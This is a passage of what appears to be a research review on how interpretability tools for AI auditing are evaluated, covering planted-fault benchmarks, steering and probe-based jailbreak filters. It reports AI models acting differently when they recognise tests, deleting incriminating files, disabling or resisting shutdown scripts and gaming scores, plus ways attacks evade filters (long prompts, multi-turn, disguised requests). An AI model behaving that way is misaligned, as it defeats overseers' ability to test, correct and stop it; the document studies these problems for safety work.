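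These tests are surrogates for the agent's success, but much closer ones than reconstruction error or a faithfulness score, because they measure whether the evidence concerns the right fault. The paper describes the tests for nine of the 12 tools, all but the scaffolded ones. If the tests predicted uplift well, the nine tools would rank in roughly the same order on the tests as they do with the agent. The paper charts the test results but doesn't report a correlation with uplift. A correlation would be imprecise anyway, because there are only nine tools and they all share one chat-only baseline.

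The strong-evidence test could explain some of the gap because it counts outputs that point to the real behaviour but doesn't penalise outputs that point elsewhere. A tool could pass with one good clue and nine false leads, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer would have to follow up all ten. Honesty steering was vulnerable to this problem because the researchers set its strength using the rate of strong evidence, while also checking that the answers stayed coherent. It performed worst of all the tools in the experiment.

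For SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, the tests also use the model's activations on a single question, "What is your goal?", while the agent received results from 50 prompts. A tool's rank in the tests could therefore differ from its rank with the agent partly because the activations were different.

The two tests can also give different results. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes one researcher's attempt to apply both to another white-box tool, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. For models that wrote exploitable flaws into the scoring rules used to train other AI systems, the tool scored 0 on the single-turn test and 0.34 on the strong-evidence test. The best-scoring way of choosing which descriptions to include also differed between the tests. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only five runs per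 model, but a developer could choose a different design depending on which test it used.

### Weak investigators and poorly packaged tools

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent safety research, concludes that the bottleneck in AuditBench was the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which it calls "quite weak" as an auditor. The gap's causes fit this explanation, since a better investigator would presumably use the tools more, drop false leads sooner and realise what a feature about programming contests implied. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that packaging may matter less as agents improve.

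Packaging affected the results of this experiment. Having a second model write the prompts raised the success rate with text completion by about 23 points, although the underlying technique was the same. The researchers also packaged the white-box tools by filtering their output in several stages, but the agent couldn't control what the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools examined. These tools returned results for the same 50 prompts every time, and the agent couldn't look at the model's activations during a conversation it found suspicious. Nor could it write its own questions for the activation oracle, although answering such questions is an oracle's main purpose. The scaffolded black-box tools, by contrast, accepted hints from the agent about what to try.

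In another respect, the experiment favoured white-box tools. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning and prefilling, which are black-box attacks, but had done nothing comparable to hide the behaviours from tools that read activations. One commenter on the announcement was surprised that white-box tools still did not perform better, and took this as a meaningful reason to expect less of them in auditing. Another agreed, but thought the result counted mainly against current methods, because researchers have explored only a small part of the possible methods. That seems fair, but it gives safety teams no reason to rely on today's tools.

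Better agents and better-packaged tools didn't solve the problem in a later experiment. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a much stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, would renaming two parameters in a piece of code stop the model from misreading it? The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, make up to five calls to an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. This time it could choose which part of the conversation to examine and write its own questions for the oracle.

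None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The researchers also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better prompts and settings for each tool, and it found none that helped. The tools' output did change the agents' answers, sometimes helping and sometimes misleading them. But it was rarely a direct answer to the question. Among edits that changed the model's behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly described a cause and effect for only 0.6%.

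The researchers helped create two of the three tools, so a bias against the tools is unlikely. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a planted fault, and may be harder for these tools. The agent already had the whole conversation, and the tools mostly described concepts that were present without indicating which ones mattered.

The same kind of tool has done better in an auditing game. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that tries to recover the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents investigating the model from Marks's game were better at finding the root cause of its behaviour with an NLA than without one.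 Agents with an NLA could succeed without the model's training data, which earlier agents had depended on.

This is also a rare case where output became more useful as an internal score improved. The researchers first trained the NLA on summaries of texts written by Claude, then trained it further, mainly to reduce reconstruction error. Its descriptions became more informative as training went on, though some details were still false. A description might name a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. But the general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Auditors can therefore treat the descriptions as leads to check, as the researchers do.

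A developer auditing its own model would have both kinds of tool, and would want to know what a white-box tool adds to the best black-box one. AuditBench didn't measure this, because its agent never had more than one extra tool at a time. On the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features raised detection from one run in 16 to eight. But with scaffolded prefilling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so adding SAE features could have added at most one more successful run.

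## Whether test models and proxy tasks stand in for real safety problems

Success in an auditing game is itself a surrogate, because the game tests whether people can find a planted fault, and developers need to find faults that nobody planted. Researchers have not run enough trials with both kinds of fault to calculate how well success on one predicts success on the other, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Results depend heavily on how researchers planted the fault, and three tools that had helped in auditing games did not help with behaviour that arose by itself. Developers use interpretability on real models, most successfully in probes that filter out dangerous requests. The clearest benefit of these probes so far is lower cost.

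### Two links instead of one

With a proxy task, a score has to predict success on the task, and success on the task has to predict the safety outcome. Two fairly strong links can still make a useless chain. Let r₁ be the correlation, across trials, between effects on the score and effects on proxy-task success, and r₂ the correlation between effects on proxy-task success and effects on the outcome. The correlation between effects on the score and effects on the outcome could then be as low as

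r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, this minimum is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the score might have no predictive value. If both are 0.95, the minimum is about 0.8. Cancer regulators have a similar problem when a confirmatory trial measures a second surrogate instead of survival.

Serious natural faults are rare, so r₂ is very hard to measure. Researchers have instead studied the easier questions of whether a tool still works when they plant the same fault in a different way, and whether it helps with natural behaviour whose cause they can check.

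### The same fault planted in seven ways

Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model with a planted fault, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small open models three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

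The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents that conveyed the quirk, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, using each kind of data either alone or mixed half-and-half with unrelated data. In the seventh, they altered some of the data from one stage of a model's original training and repeated that stage, so the model acquired the quirk along with everything else it was learning. This last method is probably the closest to how a natural fault arises.

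This produced 61 models. The researchers then trained 96 "students", each of which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to audit, so the researchers adjusted the training to make different versions of a quirk appear about equally often on relevant prompts. Most versions were within 6 percentage points of the one trained with the seventh method. On unrelated prompts, the 61 models showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time on average. AuditBench also used several training methods but did not equalize how often its models showed their quirks.

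The researchers tried four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk tried to name it from the activation oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Investigator's accuracy with an activation oracle |
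|---|---:|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

A research team could therefore report that its oracle usually fails or that it works quite often, depending on how the team made its test models. There is no simple correction, because the training method that made a quirk easiest to find varied by quirk, tool and base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to make quirks harder to find, substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The submarine quirk was harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues planted it using AI-written data instead of data adapted from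 existing sources. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the variation.

In medical terms, the context of use has to include how researchers planted the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours planted by one method may all share whatever traces that method leaves, so they are not fourteen independent tests of a tool. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use several training methods, match how often the planted behaviour appears, and include students of models trained on pairs of answers. These students are easy to make and hard to audit.

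Their main tests were also easier than most real audits, because the tools could compare each model with the version from before it had the quirk. Developers of new models often have no such version. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a liking for Italian food is very different from deception. Larger models with more dangerous faults could be easier or harder to audit.

### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

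Even a carefully planted fault may differ from a natural one. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that had arisen naturally, which they identified with an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They found that three tools did not help an agent predict the effects of edits to prompts.

The procedure has four steps. First, the model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. Next, the investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, an AI judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

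In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, so Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

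The explanation might be incomplete, but the effect of the edit was measured, and Karvonen and colleagues based their test only on such effects. Each question was a claim that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed the rate by 83 points. The false claims were plausible because each came from a hypothesis the investigator had thought worth testing. After removing claims with vague causes, effects that did not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

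The table gives the AUROC of each agent's predictions.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. Giving Opus more tool calls, or results for more parts of the conversation, never changed its AUROC by much more than 0.01. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, a second, smaller model.

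The tools provided some information, but the agent could already infer nearly all of it from the conversation. In a subset of the claims, an AI judge found a clue supporting the proposed cause in the NLA's output for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the agent's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The NLA also made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

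Two examples from earlier runs show how the NLA could help or mislead. In one, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The agent had to predict whether Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the agent correctly became more doubtful that the added requirement would change Gemma's answer.

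In another conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting.

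### Why planted faults leave traces

The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because training a model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave concepts active that are unrelated to the prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to give clues to a secret word without revealing it. An auditor can often find the word by checking which concepts are active just before the model answers and picking out one that doesn't appear in the prompt.

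Gemma's mistake involves no such anomaly. The prompt contains the words "max" and "min" and the answer contains the wrong range, so nobody would be surprised to find concepts for both in the activations. The auditor needs to know whether one caused the other, and the tools' output almost never contains evidence about that.

This explanation fits some of the results in *The Model Organism Lottery*, since quirks that came from altered data in the original training were among the hardest to find. It fits others less well, because mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not make quirks harder to find as consistently as we would expect if narrow training were the whole problem.

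### The case for using a proxy anyway

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their test. They allowed only tools that read activations. They excluded steering the model and replacing its activations, which are some of the most useful methods in interpretability, because an agent might have used them to approximate the edit and observe the result. The highest AUROC a tool could reach is also unclear, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. In practice, nobody needs a tool for this task, since anyone who can query the model can run the edit.

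They argue that this last weakness is largely unavoidable. Developers most need interpretability for questions they can't check in any other way, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. But researchers can't grade a tool on questions whose answers they don't know. At best, they can build a proxy whose questions have the same form (a model did something odd, so why did it happen?) and whose answers they can measure. A tool that does well on the proxy deserves somewhat more trust on the questions nobody can check, and failure is a reason to worry.

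This is a good argument for having a proxy, but it doesn't show that CHIVE is the right one. Editing a prompt can reveal only causes that are in the prompt. A developer may be more worried about a goal the model acquired in training, and a tool might detect that goal even if it failed on every CHIVE claim. Similarly, interferon-gamma prevented infections even though it had no detectable effect on bacterial killing.

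Supporters of NLAs also tend to recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, whereas CHIVE tests whether a tool helps an agent choose between hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues respond with a small experiment on four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

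There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. But if the result holds more widely, capable models can already suggest causes on their own, and auditors mainly need help deciding which suggestion is right. Tools that suggest hypotheses could still be useful for scanning many conversations in which nobody has yet noticed anything to explain.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

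The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model it released in September 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. The model did not misbehave in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

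The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. They took ten from SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made four more from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing the model as being tested and another describing it as having an ordinary conversation. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

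All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5% for most of the directions, but reached 8–9% for the most effective ones. Steering away from ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which suggests the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

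The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers chose the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible while keeping the model coherent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that test awareness affected the model's behaviour than of how large the effect was. The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing awareness raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent at most, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In tests involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

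Anthropic observed an altered model in invented scenarios, but the outcome that matters is how the unaltered model behaves in real use when nothing suggests a test. The company also acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, while unsteered models usually discuss such a decision when they misbehave.

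This is still one of the better examples of interpretability contributing to a safety assessment. Ordinary testing had produced a score of 0%, and the experiment gave Anthropic a specific reason not to rely on that score. The company concluded that it needed more realistic tests, but it also judged, on all the evidence, that the model was very likely among the most trustworthy yet released. It is hard to know what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

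Test awareness has remained a problem. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos again increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. Outside evaluators now study the problem too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and also measured whether the models could tell a test from deployment.

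Other evidence has since changed Anthropic's risk assessment more visibly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Some of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from an SAE. Barez and colleagues call SAEs and similar networks "proxy models" because they stand in for the model under study, and say that relying on them raises a "proxy fidelity problem". Proxy models differ from proxy tasks, but they raise a similar doubt. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so a proxy model may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has.

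Suppose a model adds three numbers by first calculating a + b, while its substitute first calculates b + c. Both output 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), and their outputs match for every other input too, so comparing outputs can't reveal the difference. A researcher can reveal it by running both on (1, 2, 3) but replacing the intermediate result with the one from another input, such as (10, 0, 0). The model's intermediate result becomes 10, so it outputs 10 + 3 = 13. The substitute's becomes 0, so it outputs 1 + 0 = 1.

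This is a simple version of an interchange intervention, which Barez and colleagues consider a promising way to test substitutes and train more faithful ones. They also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much a substitute's calculations can differ from the model's, given how accurately the substitute reconstructs the model's activations.

The problem is worst for negative findings. If researchers look for a "deception circuit" in a test model and find nothing, they have learned only that their search didn't find one in that model. Barez and colleagues consider this far from a useful guarantee when safety is at stake. They recommend that researchers state which parts they searched and with what tools, instead of reporting that no such circuit exists.

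Anthropic's positive result is less vulnerable because its researchers steered the real model and watched its behaviour change, so they did not need the SAE to be a perfect copy. The result on financial crimes is harder to interpret. The model may have behaved well whether or not it recognised a test, or the 14 directions may have missed the part of its test awareness that affected its behaviour.

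### Anthropic's probe against jailbreaks

Probes that filter out dangerous requests come closer to a measurable safety outcome. Their developers know in advance what to detect and have labelled examples, and the filter can act on a probe's score without anyone interpreting it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filter against universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a dangerous subject such as chemical or biological weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the answer is stopped.

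People hired to attack the filter tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
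| One language model reading both sides of the conversation | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models, the cheaper one screening first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and convincing. The filter with a probe costs an eighth as much as the cheapest filter without one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the filter with a probe adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company's first filter of this kind added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected.

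The evidence that the probe makes the filter harder to defeat is weaker. The filter with two language models had about 0.0088 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. At that rate, attackers would find about 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one against the filter with the probe could easily be luck.

A separate test gives better evidence that the probe adds something. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a language model together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two language models did together. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with the language models' mistakes than those did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight each pair using the same data they tested it on, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. But a simple average of the probe and language model did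 almost as well. AuditBench left open whether a white-box tool adds a worthwhile amount to a strong black-box one, and for this task it appears to.

The traffic figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real conversations without blocking any. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the comparison is with the 0.38% it had reported for its first filter. In the table, two of the filters without a probe flagged slightly less traffic.

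Anthropic therefore measured what the filter cost, how much real traffic it flagged, and how often paid attackers got past it. It did not measure whether the filter stopped anyone from causing harm, because attacks by people who really want to build a weapon are too rare to measure.

### Google's probes against cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained them on short prompts and conversations, then also tested them on other kinds of input. The table compares a simple linear probe with the design they chose and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify the prompts.

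| Type of error | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
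| Missed attacks that an AI model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, but a developer who tested it only on short prompts would think it just somewhat worse than the others.

The linear probe can miss a short harmful request in a long text because it averages the scores of all the words. Suppose each word of a harmful 20-word request scores 5, and each of the 900,000 words of ordinary code around it scores −1. The average is almost exactly −1, which looks harmless. The chosen probe instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive words or word fragments, which here is 5.

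False alarms matter a lot because real attacks are rare. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million prompts and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the probe's threshold.

They also tried sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts that the probe was unsure about. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in the error rates was large. The chosen probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. But the researchers write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

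Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. But the error rates above come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the deployed filter stops.

Missed attacks are hard to count in deployment because, as Barez and colleagues warn, interpretability tools can fail silently. Users may complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but an attacker who gets past the filter has good reason to keep quiet.

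## The dispute over requiring a downstream task

Unlike a filter for dangerous requests, much interpretability research has no definite task to be tested on, and the field disagrees about whether it should. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team urged researchers to judge their work by tasks outside interpretability. Critics replied that this would discourage the most important discoveries. A reasonable compromise might follow medicine, where laboratory scientists don't have to show that patients live longer, but a company that claims its drug helps patients must prove it. The comparison is weakest for the gravest risks, where nobody can wait for the outcome.

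### Google DeepMind's proposal

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it stopped and what it does instead. The team says a project should start from a "North Star", a final goal that is a step towards a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. Because this goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, researchers also choose a proxy task on today's models.

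| Final goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future models | Have investigators find a goal that other researchers planted |
| Detect deception in future models | Detect current models' lies in realistic settings, such as about having faked a test |
| Control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Stop a model learning a cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data |

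The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would make you believe you had got closer to the final goal. If it wouldn't, you need another task. Reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor proxy by this test, because the team sees no clear final goal that it serves. The team also has doubts about the deception task in the table, since researchers first have to find natural examples and establish that they are deception.

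Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

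Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, and aims for two weeks in its own work. When the time is up, researchers should look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should either extend the limit once or try a different approach or project.

The team's reasons come partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it learned little in the first half of the year, when it was improving reconstruction scores. Nobody could say how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what a lower but still substantial error meant for the intended uses. Testing the autoencoders on practical tasks was much more informative.

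The team also thinks complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models have begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests and gaming their scores, so researchers have better proxy tasks than they did a few years ago. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be useful by then.

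Researchers test a proxy task by judging what they would believe if they succeeded at it, and the people judging are usually the ones who chose the task. This resembles the FDA's "reasonably likely" grade for surrogates, except that no regulator checks the answer and no confirmatory trial follows. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly plan to lie. It advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but gives no procedure for noticing when success at a task no longer indicates progress toward its goal.

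### Predictions as proxy tasks

Critics often complain that proxy tasks are too narrow to measure understanding. The team replies that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that might turn out false. For example, researchers proposed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, which anyone with access to the model can check.

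In another project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. They then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The team counts this as a proxy task even though the researchers devised it after they had the idea.

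With tasks defined this broadly, most good laboratory science already meets the requirement. The main restriction is that the prediction should not be purely about interpretability's own concepts. In the team's view, showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is stronger evidence than showing that a feature affects the model and has a label about testing.

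A correct prediction shows only that a finding is true. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that a true finding may still be useless, so he also wants a link to a final goal. Researchers can check the prediction by experiment, but they mostly have to argue for the link.

### The case for basic science

In the lead comment on Google DeepMind's post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects to choosing projects by a theory of change, an account given in advance of how the work will improve the world. He expects this to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that requiring results within ten years would have made this even harder.

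David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, makes a similar case from the history of glassmaking in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). By his account, Venetian craftsmen around 1600 had turned fine glass into spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo then used Venetian glass to build a telescope and showed the city's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. But he also pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and discovered moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives us a second example of intelligence, one we can take apart.

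A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added this context to his essay. With that correction, the example is close to what Google DeepMind recommends for exploratory work, which is to look somewhere promising and then check what you find. The difference is that Galileo's question mattered to science but had no intended use.

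In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts lists examples from AI in which findings about the insides of networks later led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier to design one that was the best available at the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers improve a rival type of model. These benefits arrived fairly quickly, but they are improvements in performance, which don't necessarily make a model safer.

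Google DeepMind accepts much of this objection. It says that undirected research may well produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks the next researcher to choose a project should usually be more practical, because most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. It finds it hard to tell whether too many people already work on complete reverse-engineering in particular. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on the pragmatic approach, so it is no longer a fringe position.

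In an exchange with Ngo, Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, argued that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Ngo wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it worked, would let us know in advance that a model was safe. He thinks practical work might also reduce risk, but only with luck. Another commenter noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

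The examples of Newton, Darwin and Galileo can't settle this dispute, because we remember these scientists for succeeding. To compare curiosity-driven research with practical research, we would also need to know how many curious people spent years on questions that led nowhere and how many practical projects missed something important, and neither side has those numbers.

### The case for complete understanding

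Other researchers still want to understand networks completely. Amodei has described this aim as something like a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. Leo Gao, who worked on autoencoders for GPT-4, defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his own views and not those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

He gives two reasons. The first is that understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas with a proper debugger the programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. The second reason is that future models will probably be very different from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting which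 changes will break it.

Gao still wants to measure progress, and he thinks improved versions of faithfulness and feature-quality scores are good guides to it. One demanding test replaces a model's real activations with activations predicted from the written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests for now and move to stronger ones as methods improve.

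As evidence of progress, he compares his team's results with the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary, which contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also uses a stricter faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of text instead of only text from the task. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing one.

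Google DeepMind would judge this work by whether it helps with a task, and Gao by whether it brings complete understanding closer. A perfect score on Gao's strongest tests would be hard to dismiss as a surrogate, since the explanation would reproduce everything the model does. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because an explanation that is 90% complete might be nearly as useful as a perfect one, or it might omit the part that makes a model dangerous, as the linear copies of neural networks omitted what made the networks accurate.

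One commenter on Gao's post doubted that a person could understand a model completely. The commenter argued that to be sure of even one answer, you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and that a model contains far too much detail for that. The commenter then asked how Gao's aim differs from the pragmatic one if he would settle for less than complete understanding. The commenter still liked most of the research and thought much of it was more likely than other approaches to apply to very different models.

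*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to combine the two aims. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effect of altering its activations. The assistant might then understand the model even if no person did. In one version, the assistant has to compress the activations into a short list of concepts and answer questions from that list alone, so that people can check its reasoning.

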